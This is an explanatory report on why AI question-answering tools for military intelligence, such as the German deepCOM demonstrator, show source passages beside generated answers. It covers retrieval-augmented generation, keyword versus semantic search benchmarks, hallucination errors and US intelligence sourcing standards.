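# Why AI question-answering tools for military intelligence show source passages with their answers

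## What does a question-answering tool do for an intelligence analyst?

A question-answering tool for military intelligence takes a question in ordinary language, searches a collection of reports or articles, and returns a short written answer. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, usually writes that answer. Some tools also show the source passage, the part of the original document that the answer is based on. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from deepCOM, an experimental German tool. Asked how the US attacked Al Shayrat airfield in Syria, deepCOM answered "with Tomahawk cruise missiles" and, below that, showed a paragraph from a news article about the 59 missiles that President Trump announced in April 2017. It shows the paragraph because the way the model reaches an answer is not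 always understandable or correct.

### The intelligence cycle

Military intelligence collects and analyses information so that commanders can make decisions. Nitzl and colleagues follow the usual description of this work as a cycle of five phases. Their test case, a poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, illustrates the phases.

In the first phase, planning and direction, a commander sets out what he needs to know, usually as questions such as "Who controlled the area?", "Who does Germany hold responsible?" and "How did Russia react to the American air strike?" The next phase is collection, in which information may come from human informants, images, intercepted signals or open sources such as newspapers. In the test case, it all came from news sites. Processing then turns the raw material into something an analyst can use, by translating foreign texts, decoding,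 and putting informants' statements into a standard report format.

In the fourth phase, analysis and production, the analyst compares the new material with what the service already knows and writes an assessment, often from reports that are incomplete or contradict each other. Western governments, for example, said that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit an insurgent gas store there. In the last phase, dissemination, the commander receives the written report or briefing. His next questions start the cycle again, though in practice work returns to earlier phases well before then.

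A question-answering tool belongs in processing and analysis, where text piles up faster than people can read it. Knighton (2026), in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, said the problem in modern warfare is increasingly "information overload" and no longer just a lack of information. Jones (2026), in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, said the role of Britain's Defence Intelligence, which has nearly 4,000 specialists, is to "find the signal in the noise". Seven experienced German analysts needed almost four hours on average to work through the Khan Shaykhun questions, even though they had only 50 articles to search.

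The tool helps an analyst find the relevant passage faster. The analyst still has to decide which questions are worth asking. The tool also doesn't guarantee that a source is reliable, as Nitzl and colleagues point out, so an analyst can still get a bad answer from a bad report.

### A list, an extract or an answer

Search software can give an analyst three different kinds of result. An ordinary keyword search returns a list of documents, ranked by the query words they contain. The list itself contains no claims about Syria, so the analyst has to open the documents to find out what they say.

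A copied extract contains a claim in the words of whoever wrote the document. The software may have picked the wrong sentence, or left out the next one, in which the writer may withdraw the claim, but the copied words do appear in the document.

When the tool generates an answer, the model writes the text itself. It can condense a paragraph to four words or combine two reports that never mention each other, and the result can be a statement that no document contains.

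deepCOM returns both copied and generated text. Depending on how complex the question is, it formulates the answer itself or takes it directly from a document. The two sample answers that Nitzl and colleagues print both stand under the plain heading "Answer", and from the heading alone a reader could not tell whether the wording is the model's or a journalist's.

### Why a language model can write fluent falsehoods

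An LLM learns from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. It then writes piece by piece, each piece being a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next piece, given the question and everything written so far, and one of the likely pieces goes onto the page. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | question) = P(piece 1 | question) × P(piece 2 | question, piece 1) × P(piece 3 | question, pieces 1 and 2) × …

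If the text so far reads "The US attacked the airfield with", the model might give "Tomahawk" a probability of 0.6, "cruise" 0.2 and "guided" 0.05 (the figures are invented). These probabilities measure how well each word fits, based on the training text. The result often agrees with the facts because the training text contains many of them, but the calculation doesn't include checking the sentence against what happened at the airfield.

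Even if the press hardly covered a raid, the model can supply a weapon, a number, a place and a date for it, because its training text contains thousands of sentences about other raids, which tend to include those details. The model produces invented details by the same procedure as true ones, so they read just as smoothly, and an analyst cannot treat good style as a sign of good information.

Many LLM systems choose at random among the likely continuations, and developers can train a model to reply that it does not know. Nitzl and colleagues therefore put it a little too strongly when they write that an LLM "always gives the answer with the highest probability", even when the texts contain too little to answer from. The random choice also means that the same question can get different answers. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked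 Microsoft's Copilot which military documents would benefit from summaries. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list had grown to include after-action reviews and even virtual-reality simulations, for no reason they could see. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. Newer models are far more capable, but they also write by predicting the next piece of text.

### What retrieval changes

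Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant passages and giving them to a model to use in its answer. In a typical system, the tool first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, the tool searches the index for the few passages that seem closest to the question. It then combines the question and passages into one input, usually with an instruction to answer only from the passages, and the model writes an answer as it would for any other input.

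The probabilities now depend on different text. When "59 Tomahawk cruise missiles" appears a few lines above, "Tomahawk" becomes by far the most likely continuation, even if the model's training data contained nothing about the strike. This is useful to an intelligence service because a commercial model has not been trained on its classified reports, and no model has been trained on this morning's reports. With RAG, the service can add a report to the collection and ask about it soon afterwards without retraining the model. RAG also gives the tool a definite set of passages to show next to the answer.

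RAG makes hallucination less likely but does not rule it out. For these tools, a hallucination is a statement in a generated answer that the documents given to the model do not support, though many writers use the word more loosely for anything false that a model produces. The model may misread a passage, merge two passages, or add something from its training. Such an addition may be true, but it is still a hallucination because a reader who checks the passage will not find it there. An answer can also be supported but incorrect, as when the model accurately repeats a newspaper's error.

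Johansson and Riihonen also asked Copilot about the risks of using LLMs on sensitive military data. Its replies listed hallucination among the dangers, and RAG and human oversight among the remedies. Engineers commonly recommend the same remedies, but a chatbot's opinion of them is weak evidence. The deepCOM tests offer more concrete evidence. When its makers tried different settings for automatic summaries, the summaries worked well in general, but the model added too much "world knowledge" from its training data, even though it had been given the original text.

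### deepCOM

deepCOM is the tool for which the reasons behind this design, and its effect on users, are best documented in public. Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, developed it for a study with the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, one of the German armed forces' own universities. Nitzl and colleagues stress that it is a demonstrator and "not a working product". They wanted software that assists analysts without replacing them, and they ask that analysts always be able to understand the information behind an assessment. The interface and the output are in German, because German services write their own reports in German even though much of their work with allies is in English.

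The tool's main function is semantic search, which compares the meaning of a question with the meaning of passages instead of counting shared words. The user types a question and gets an answer with its sources. The tool also has two other functions, both meant to help an analyst decide quickly whether a text is worth reading.

One function is automatic summarisation. deepCOM reduces each paragraph to a sentence, which cuts a report to between a third and a half of its length. A published example shows how this can change the meaning. The original German sentence reports that an unidentified gas escaped during an air strike on the small rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun in northwestern Syria, at about seven on a Tuesday morning. The summary keeps the town, the strike and the unidentified gas, and omits the time, the region and the rebels, as expected of a summary. But it also turns "during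 an air strike" into a statement that the air strike released the gas. That wording is compatible with both rival accounts of the attack, but governments were arguing about exactly how the gas got out, so an analyst would want to see the original sentence before relying on the shorter one.

The other function labels the times, places, organisations and people in every report, colours them in the text, and can show the places on a world map. To do this, it also has to reduce inflected German words to their base form, so that "Mittelmeers" and "Mittelmeere" both count as "Mittelmeer", the Mediterranean. It is largely accurate, though it sometimes labels a person as a place. It uses a different, older kind of language model that doesn't generate text, so its mistakes are wrong labels rather than invented sentences.

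The study tested all three functions together with a small group of soldiers working under time pressure, and those who had the functions did better than those who did not.

### Use in 2026

As of late 2026, the American armed forces use generative AI for everyday office work, and several European forces are testing or buying AI tools. Public statements rarely make clear whether a given intelligence tool answers questions from documents, let alone whether it shows the source passages. Most of the tools officials announce are either more general than deepCOM or do a different job.

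The largest American system is GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for back-office work and other tasks. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes a senior official who said 1.7 million out of 3 million people had used it, about half a million of them more or less daily. A day later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. The two figures are inconsistent, but use is very wide by either one. Harper also reports a plan to put the leading models on the secret and top-secret networks, which matters more for intelligence work.

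The CIA has been more specific about analysts. According to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, deputy director Michael Ellis said on 9 April 2026 that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms in the coming years. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, and sort incoming material for people to review. Drafting a judgment goes well beyond finding out which missile hit an airfield. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. He also disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and said he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

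*NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, hopes to do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a planned reorganisation that gives the agency a mission centre for AI, with full operation due in January 2027.

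The German military is still evaluating 30 AI tools for faster battlefield decisions, and the head of its cyber command hopes for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). The same article reports that the United States, NATO commands and several allies are already deploying Maven, a system from the American company Palantir. Maven analyses battlefield data, including images and video, so it is related to deepCOM but is not its successor. According to hartpunkt's *Internet Reconnaissance* (2026), the Bundeswehr also intends to spend about 50 million euros on a tool that collects, analyses and visualises freely accessible information from the internet. This material is closer to what deepCOM handles. NATO's public work on LLMs includes a research group on their military applications,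 which Johansson and Riihonen describe as looking for use cases while watching for hallucination and political bias.

British defence staff have Chat-MoD, which Soldier's *Move over Chat GPT* describes as a secure counterpart to ChatGPT that uses internal and external sources to answer questions. In June 2026, Knighton said that intelligence analysts were "bottlenecked by legacy processes and tools" and that military uses of AI remained small in scale and partly experimental. He said a new task force would first work on combining intelligence from many sources. UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to all staff from the same day, promises systems that process intelligence data quickly and "with a high degree of assurance". For now, much of that assurance has to come from staff, because the ministry leaves it to them to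 verify AI-generated information, as Thomas (2026) reported in November in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, based on a reply to a freedom-of-information request.

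## What does asking a question offer that keyword search does not?

Nitzl and colleagues say that military analysts can usually search their text databases only by keyword, because the databases have to stay in a secure environment. They think keyword search serves analysts badly, and they built deepCOM's question function to replace it.

### The case against keywords

To use keyword search, an analyst has to break a question into words that a useful article would probably contain. This removes prepositions, grammatical cases and verb forms, so "attack by Syria" and "attack on Syria" become the same two keywords. It is also awkward, since the analyst already has the question ready and the big internet search engines accept whole questions. And if the software ranks texts by how often the keywords occur, the top result can have nothing to do with the question.

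An article can contain the right keywords and still not help answer a question. All 50 articles in the deepCOM study contain "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful for the questions about the Khan Shaykhun attack. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, for example in stock market news, and the rest had no connection with it. The researchers deliberately picked the articles this way as a distraction, so the proportions don't show how often keywords fail in ordinary work.

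deepCOM takes the question whole. To show the benefit, Nitzl and colleagues asked about one American air strike in two ways, with two spellings of the airfield's Arabic name. "How was the US air strike on Ash Sha'irat carried out?" got the answer "with Tomahawk missiles". "How did the US attack Al Shayrat airfield?" got "with Tomahawk cruise missiles". Under each answer stood a different German passage. The passage for Ash Sha'irat reports that more than 72 hours went by between the pictures of the chemical attack and the American response, and that President Trump then announced the firing of dozens of Tomahawks. The other is the passage about 59 missiles.

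Both passages spell the name "Al Shayrat", so a search for the exact words "Ash Sha'irat" would have missed them. Neither contains the usual German word for "air strike". The word for the weapon is "Raketen" (missiles) in one and "Marschflugkörper" (cruise missiles) in the other, which probably explains the small difference between the answers.

This demonstration is good, but it covers only two questions, and it doesn't quite support the researchers' comment that the answer is independent of the exact wording. The weapon is the same in both answers, but an analyst who asked only once would have read either "dozens" or "59" in the source passage, depending on how they phrased the question.

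### How BM25 ranks documents

The search that Nitzl and colleagues criticise ranks texts by the sheer number of matching words. Search engines have had something better since 1994, a scoring formula called BM25 (short for "Best Match 25"). *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025), a paper about a question-answering tool for students, gives it in this form:

score(Q, d) = sum over the query words q of: IDF(q) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl))

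IDF(q) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

Q is the query and d is a document. For each query word, f is the number of times it occurs in d. |d| is the length of d, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The developer chooses k₁ and b, typically 1.5 and 0.75.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives more weight to words that appear in fewer articles. All 50 of the deepCOM articles contain "Syria", so its weight is only 0.01. If two of the 50 contained "Tomahawk" (an invented figure), that word's weight would be 3.0. Forty mentions of Syria would then add almost nothing to an article's score, while a single "Tomahawk" in an article of average length would add more than a hundred times as much.

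The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition. In an article of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two occurrences by 1.43 and ten by only 2.17. The factor never reaches 2.5, however often the word appears. The formula also adjusts for length, since a long article will contain more of any word by chance. In an article twice the average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 0.69 instead of 1.

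According to the textbook page *Okapi BM25*, the formula only registers whether a word is present when k₁ is 0, and comes close to using the raw count when k₁ is very large. When b is 0, it ignores length. Raw word counting is therefore roughly BM25 with a very large k₁, no correction for length and no extra weight for rare words, which makes it a weak baseline for deepCOM.

BM25 also partly answers the complaint about breaking up questions. An analyst can paste in the whole question, because words such as "how" and "the" occur in nearly every document and so have almost no weight. But BM25 ignores word order, so it still can't distinguish an attack by Syria from an attack on Syria if both texts contain the same words. And if a document never uses a query word, f is 0 and the word adds nothing to the score, so a search for "Ash Sha'irat" gives a zero to every article that spells it "Al Shayrat".

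### Comparing meanings

Semantic search gets around this by comparing numbers. An embedding model, a kind of neural network, turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers long. Developers train the model on texts that belong together, such as questions and the passages that answer them, so that matching texts get similar embeddings and unrelated texts get different ones. The tool calculates an embedding for every passage in advance. When a user asks a question, the tool calculates an embedding for it and looks for the passages with the most similar embeddings.

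The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's list and p the passage's. |q| and |p| are the lengths of the arrows, so dividing by them leaves only the direction. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, the question about the airfield is (2, 1), a passage about the missiles is (4, 3), and a stock market report is (−1, 3). The missile passage scores 11 / (2.24 × 5) = 0.98, and the stock market report scores 1 / (2.24 × 3.16) = 0.14.

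The list of numbers represents the whole passage, so an unfamiliar spelling has a limited effect. The list for a question about an American attack on a Syrian airfield will be close to the lists for passages about that event, even if one word is spelled differently. The model's training text may well have contained both spellings.

The same blending can also hide important differences. Two reports on strikes against different airfields, or an old and a new version of the same assessment, may have nearly identical embeddings because almost everything in them matches except the name or date the analyst cares about. A ranking based on embeddings is also hard to explain. With BM25, the software can highlight the words that made a document rank highly. The individual numbers in an embedding usually have no meaning that a person could name, so an analyst can't tell from a cosine of 0.98 why a passage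 came first.

### Hybrid search

Since keyword and semantic search fail in different places, many tools run both and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because a BM25 score might be 3 or 30 and a cosine is never above 1. A common solution is reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed as a simple baseline and then found hard to beat. It ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in each list:

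fused score = sum over the lists of: 1 / (k + rank), with k = 60

Suppose passage A comes first in the keyword list and tenth in the semantic list. Its score is 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. Passage B comes third in both lists and scores 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher. With k at 0 instead of 60, A would have ranked higher, by 1.1 to 0.67. A larger k reduces the advantage of ranking very high in one list, which is useful when one of the searches puts an odd result at the top.

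Cormack and colleagues chose a k of 60 after merging the results of 30 versions of one search engine. The exact value made little difference. On their accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the merged list scored 0.2072 with k at 0, 0.2145 at 60 and 0.2098 at 500. The best single version scored 0.2016.

Fusion has a drawback in cases like the airfield, though. If the keyword search misses a passage because of a different spelling, the passage gets points only from the semantic search's list. Even if it ranks first there, it scores 1/61 = 0.0164, slightly less than a passage that both searches rank 61st. A tool that merges long lists this way can therefore push down the passages that semantic search was meant to find.

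### Which search finds better passages?

Semantic search did clearly better than keyword search in a study led by National Security Agency researchers and described in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the agency's technical journal, The Next Wave. The team used 120 questions and a collection of about 11 million web pages, cut into overlapping segments of ten sentences. For each question, BM25, a keyword search method, and a semantic search each picked 20 segments, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a summary from each set.

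GPT-4o also judged which summary was better. It tended to pick whichever one came first, so the team had it judge every pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same summary won both times. Semantic search won 56 times and BM25 22 times, with 42 ties. The result was almost the same when Mixtral, a model from another company, was the judge, with 56 wins for semantic search, 25 for BM25 and 39 ties.

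No people rated these summaries, and models are imperfect judges, but one check suggests that the gap was more than noise. When GPT-4o compared summaries of the same 20 BM25 segments in their original order and in random order, its judgments split almost evenly, 31 to 28, with 61 ties.

Embedding models also outperformed keyword search when people judged the results. TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the American standards institute NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports how NIST's assessors rated the passages that different systems found for 22 requests, each two or three sentences long. The score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. If only one passage is relevant, ranking it first scores 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29. Over the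 top 30 results, the keyword method BM25 scored 0.347 and two embedding models scored about 0.50.

SPLADE, a method between the two, did better still. It uses a neural network to add related words to both the query and the documents, then matches words much as a keyword search does. It scored 0.596 in the TREC test, and merging its results with those of an embedding model raised this only to 0.601. In the NSA-led study, GPT-4o chose summaries built on SPLADE over those built on embeddings by 37 to 29, though that gap could be due to chance. BM25 therefore seems to do poorly on such questions because it requires exact words, and matching words can work well once the software has added likely alternatives.

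But the questions in the NSA-led study included "dog age by teeth" and the cost of funerals in Australia, and one TREC request was about the influence of sport on society. People can write about such topics in many different words, and intelligence reports are a different kind of text.

*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi et al., 2026), published in October 2026, is the public test closest to an analyst's work. It collected 415 openly available reports on conflicts, sanctions, cyber threats and similar subjects from 122 publishers, and split them into 55,353 passages. A language model read some passages from each report and wrote questions that various kinds of analyst might ask, such as a sanctions compliance analyst. A hybrid search then fetched eight passages for each question, and the model answered from those, citing the ones it used. This produced 5,525 question-answer pairs, of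 which 4,980 passed another model's quality screening and were kept for comparing search methods.

Each method had to find the passages that the stored answer cites. BM25, a keyword search method, scored 0.787 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, over the top ten results. It was statistically tied with bge-m3, the best embedding model not used to build the test, which scored 0.785. OpenAI's larger commercial embedding model scored 0.717.

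BM25 had an advantage because it was half of the hybrid search used to build the test, and a passage that the hybrid search failed to fetch could never count as a right answer. Solopova and colleagues therefore list BM25 for reference and don't rank it as a winner. This advantage probably doesn't fully explain BM25's score, since the embedding model that supplied the other half of the hybrid search had the same advantage and scored only 0.778. BM25 may also have benefited from how the questions were worded. The model that wrote them was given the passages, so it probably reused some of their wording, which an analyst who hasn't yet read the report can't do. BM25 looks competitive on this kind of text, but the test can't establish that it is as good as the best embedding models.

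### Why names favour keywords

Solopova and colleagues think BM25 did well because geopolitical reports are full of distinctive names of people, organisations, programmes and places, and analysts' questions contain the same names. In a collection of 55,353 passages, BM25 gives a weight of 9.2 to a name that occurs in five passages and 0.7 to a word that occurs in half of them, so one matching name can outweigh a dozen ordinary words. An embedding model's training data may have contained the name rarely or never, and the name is only a small part of the text that the model turns into a list of numbers.

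Searching for a name by keyword works only if everyone spells it the same way. The GeopoliticalQA reports are all in English, and most come from institutions that edit what they publish. An intelligence service also reads texts translated from Arabic, Russian and Persian, where one village can have four spellings. In the air-strike example, the spelling of the name would have caused problems for a keyword search. An analyst can type in several spellings, but has to know them first.

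### Larger collections

Nitzl and colleagues accept that a word-counting search can handle 50 reports, but they expect it to struggle with several thousand. They think a language model's ability to use context would keep that volume manageable. They did not test this, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, using BM25 instead of raw word counts. They ran the same 500 questions on collections of different sizes, which contained artificial documents from a fictional company. One language model wrote all the answers, so the differences came from the search.

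Answers based on BM25 scored well above those based on embeddings at every collection size, though both got worse as the collection grew. With 1,144 documents, BM25 scored 74.7 out of 100 and embeddings scored 58.1. With 6,980 documents, BM25 lost less than five points, scoring 70.1 to 51.0 for embeddings. With all 511,959, the scores were 50.5 and 29.9.

The researchers had planted documents on the right subject that give the wrong version, date or decision. Matching exact words helps to reject these documents, while embeddings tend to retrieve them. Intelligence files contain many outdated and near-duplicate reports, so this part of the test seems relevant to analysts. Wang and colleagues also reworded a sample of about 150 questions to remove the benefit of shared vocabulary. BM25 still led on the smallest collection, by 63.9 to 51.8.

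The embedding model was small, which probably explains part of the gap. In GeopoliticalQA, the same model scored 0.738, and a version more than ten times its size scored 0.784. A better model might have come much closer to BM25. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that keyword search breaks down at a few thousand texts.

### Asking questions with keyword search underneath

An analyst can ask a question in ordinary language and still use keyword search. In the study by Wang and colleagues, every system took such a question and returned a written answer, including those that searched by keyword with BM25. In one version, a language model ran the keyword searches itself, starting with the original question and trying other search terms if the results weren't good enough. On a sample of 150 questions and the full collection, this version scored 69.4, compared with 54.8 for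 a single BM25 search. It also used about 17 times as much text per question, which makes it slower and more expensive.

A model working like this could search for "Al Shayrat" after "Ash Sha'irat" found nothing, as an experienced analyst would. The model would then be doing the work of breaking a question into search words, which Nitzl and colleagues regard as the main burden of keyword search. The lasting gain for the analyst is a direct answer without having to guess which words the reports use. The right kind of search to run underneath depends on the collection.

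### What keyword search keeps

Question-answering tools suit some questions better than others. The NSA-led team built a trial tool that uses hybrid search to let analysts question a large set of documents. It did well when asked for the departure time of a flight to Denver, because one document contained the answer. According to The Next Wave, it could struggle when asked to list all the products mentioned in the collection. The search might not find every mention, and the model might not have room for all the relevant documents at once. A keyword search can list every document that contains a given word, however many there are.

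A keyword search can also return nothing when no report contains the search term. If an analyst searches for a unit's name and gets no results, that is useful to know, provided the name is spelled correctly. Semantic search ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, and some passage is always the closest. Nitzl and colleagues found that deepCOM always returned a passage that could seem to answer the question, even when the articles held no answer.

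A keyword search may rank the right article too low or put a misleading one first. But it doesn't generate text, so it adds no false statements to those already in the documents.

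## Why should the analyst see the source passage as well as the answer?

deepCOM shows source passages because the way the model generates an answer is "not always comprehensible or correct", as Nitzl and colleagues put it.

A model's reasoning can be hard to follow and its answer can be wrong, but either problem can occur without the other. The intelligence staff of an American air force wing raise both in a question for researchers, Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. They write that it is difficult to understand how an LLM generates its results, and that a model may give different outputs for identical inputs or make up its sources. They add that nobody would trust a human analyst who worked like that. They still want the tool because they think a quick summary of everything the agencies know about a subject is too useful to ignore.

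### Judging an answer without understanding the model

An LLM calculates each piece of text using billions of numbers set during training. Engineers can print out all of these numbers and still not find a reason for the answer that an analyst could weigh. A source passage doesn't explain the calculation either. For example, the paragraph about the 59 missiles doesn't show how deepCOM's model arrived at "with Tomahawk cruise missiles".

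The source passage gives the analyst a reason, independent of the model, to believe the answer. Anyone who accepts what the passage reports can accept the answer, even if a random number generator had produced it. Similarly, an officer who doubts a colleague's figure asks which report it came from, and doesn't need to know what the colleague was thinking.

A source passage justifies the answer but doesn't explain how the model produced it. McMahon (2024), a senior US government intelligence analyst who wrote *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* as a fellow at Harvard, recommends that intelligence agencies build AI tools that do both, following four principles from the standards institute NIST. A tool should give evidence or reasons for its results and processes, and its users should be able to understand them. Its explanations should correctly reflect how it produced the output.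 It should also run only under the conditions its makers designed it for, and only when its confidence is high enough.

Source passages only partly explain an answer. They give evidence for it that an analyst who knows the language can understand, but they don't show how the model produced it. The model may have produced "Tomahawk" from its training text while the software attached a fitting paragraph, and the screen would look the same. NIST also asks for restraint, but deepCOM answered even when the articles held no answer.

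A source passage helps an analyst check one answer but shows very little about how reliable the model is. This does little harm when the analyst has a single factual question, such as which weapon hit the airfield, because reading the passage is enough. It matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the tool next month, since a good passage under one answer is weak evidence that later answers will be right. The analyst therefore has to check every important answer separately.

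### Errors that a passage exposes

Seeing the source passage lets the analyst compare it with the answer, which can reveal some errors but doesn't make the answer correct. The table shows three invented answers beside their passages.

| Source passage | Generated answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Before dawn on 3 May, residents saw a long column of army lorries cross the northern bridge." | About 40 army lorries crossed the northern bridge on 3 May. | Invented figure |
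| "The ministry rejected reports that its artillery had shelled the hospital." | The ministry reported that its artillery had shelled the hospital. | Misread denial |
| "On 3 May a drone hit the fuel depot at the port." From another report: "Six workers died on 5 May when shells struck the railway depot." | A drone strike on the depot on 3 May killed six workers. | Merger of two events |

An invented figure is the easiest error to catch, because the analyst can look for the number in the passage and see that it isn't there. Without the passage, the invented "about 40" would seem better than the accurate "a long column" because it sounds more exact.

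The denial is harder to check because nearly all the words match. A reader who skims the passage for "ministry", "artillery", "shelled" and "hospital" will find all four and may stop there. Only "rejected" reveals the error. A reader who notices it learns that the ministry denied the shelling, but still doesn't know whether it happened.

Every detail in the merged answer, including the drone, the date and the six deaths, appears in one report or the other, so an analyst who checked each detail separately would accept a false statement. The analyst also has to check that the details belong together, by comparing the dates and noticing that there are two depots. This works best if the tool shows both passages. If it shows only the passage about the drone, the analyst can at least see that it doesn't mention the deaths.

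A mistake in the document itself stays hidden, because the answer and the passage agree. A calculation with invented numbers shows how far checking can get. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers and the passages support 80 of them. Of these 80, 72 are correct and 8 repeat a mistake in the source. Of the 20 unsupported answers, 6 happen to be true. An analyst who accepts everything ends up with 78 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. An analyst who reads every passage and drops the unsupported answers keeps 80, of which 72 are correct:

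share of wrong answers without checking = 22 / 100 = 22%

share of wrong answers after checking = 8 / 80 = 10%

Checking leads this analyst to set aside six true answers, at least until another source supports them. To remove the last eight errors, the analyst needs a second source or some idea of how reliable the first one is, because rereading the passages won't remove them.

### Four conditions

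Showing the source passage helps only if the passage is genuine and bears on the claim, and if the analyst reads it and can understand it.

deepCOM shows text from articles in its own database, so it is unlikely to display a passage that doesn't exist. A chatbot that writes out its own references can invent them. But even a genuine passage may not be the original text. The deepCOM collection included articles from French, Russian, Arabic and Persian news sites, while the tool works in German. One of its German passages puts the gas attack at about 7 am and adds "6 Uhr in Frankreich" (6 am in France), a detail that makes most sense for French readers. It is probably a translation of a French article. If the translation contained a mistake, the answer would probably repeat it, and an analyst comparing the two would find nothing wrong.

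A source passage may not be relevant to the claim it accompanies. Nitzl and colleagues included two trick questions in their test of deepCOM. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike, and the right answer was "None". The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and again there were none. deepCOM got both wrong because it found passages that only seemed relevant. For example, an article in which an ally praises the strike would contain the right event and the name of a country, but no information about who took part.

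An analyst who reads carefully can use even an irrelevant passage as a reason to reject the answer or look for better support. For an analyst in a hurry, an irrelevant passage may be worse than none, because it makes a wrong answer look documented.

Readers often need context to understand a passage. In deepCOM's passage about "dozens" of Tomahawks, President Trump makes his announcement on "Thursday evening" and the gas attack happened on "Tuesday", so a reader needs the article's date to know which days these were. The tool can show that date and a few sentences before and after the passage. Military reports tend to need more context than news articles because they are full of abbreviations and references to earlier reports.

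The analyst also has to read the source passage, and working conditions may discourage this. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. He adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. A tool that shows a short answer above a long passage fits this description, since the analyst can easily stop after the answer.

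If the tool saves each answer together with its passages, a supervisor reviewing the draft can open the same passage the analyst saw, and so can an inspector a year later. Otherwise, a reviewer would have to ask the question again and might get a different answer.

### What American analysts must cite

Intelligence services required analysts to show their sources long before they had LLMs. McMahon traces the present American rules to a faulty 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress passed a reform law in 2004, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, turned the law's requirements into the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), first issued in 2007.

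The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the methods of the profession. Several of these concern the link between a claim and its source. Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, keep reported information separate from their own assumptions and judgements, and acknowledge significant information that contradicts them.

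A companion directive from ODNI, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also from January 2015, sets detailed rules on citation. It requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, or when a judgement, estimate, alternative hypothesis or level of confidence depends on a source. Each endnote should lead to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so an analyst who reads about a ministry's statement in a newspaper should normally look for the statement itself and cite that.

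The endnote lists the document's originator, title, date, page number and classification, and an identifier that readers can use to find it. Analysts also write a source descriptor, a short note on what affects the source's quality or credibility. It can cover the source's access to the information, possible bias, motives, expertise, the age of the information, or the chance that an adversary planted it. For secret reports, analysts take the descriptor from the report itself and must explain any substantial change. For public sources, they may write their own.

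ODNI also strongly encourages analysts to write a source summary statement, which covers the strengths and weaknesses of their sources as a whole, which sources matter most to the key judgements, and where sources confirm or contradict each other. The more complex the report and its sources, the more important this statement is.

These rules apply to finished reports that leave the agency, and are meant to help the official or commander who reads them. deepCOM shows its passages to the analyst who is still writing the report. A tool therefore doesn't break ICD 206 by leaving out a source descriptor, but the analyst has to add one before the report goes out.

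German analysts follow at least the same basic rule as American ones. In the deepCOM test, the soldiers had to name a source for each factual answer, because analysts do so in real work. The requirement also stopped them from scoring points by guessing or remembering the attack from the news.

### How far a link meets the rules

A tool that links answers to passages does some of this work for the analyst. The table compares the sourcing requirements in ICD 206 with what such a link will probably supply.

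| ICD 206 | Link from an answer to a passage |
|---|---|
| Numbered endnote for each judgement that depends on a source | One or more passages per answer; some tools link each sentence separately |
| Most original usable source | Whichever passage the search ranked highly, often a second-hand account |
| Originator, title, date, page and identifier | Available if the database stores them |
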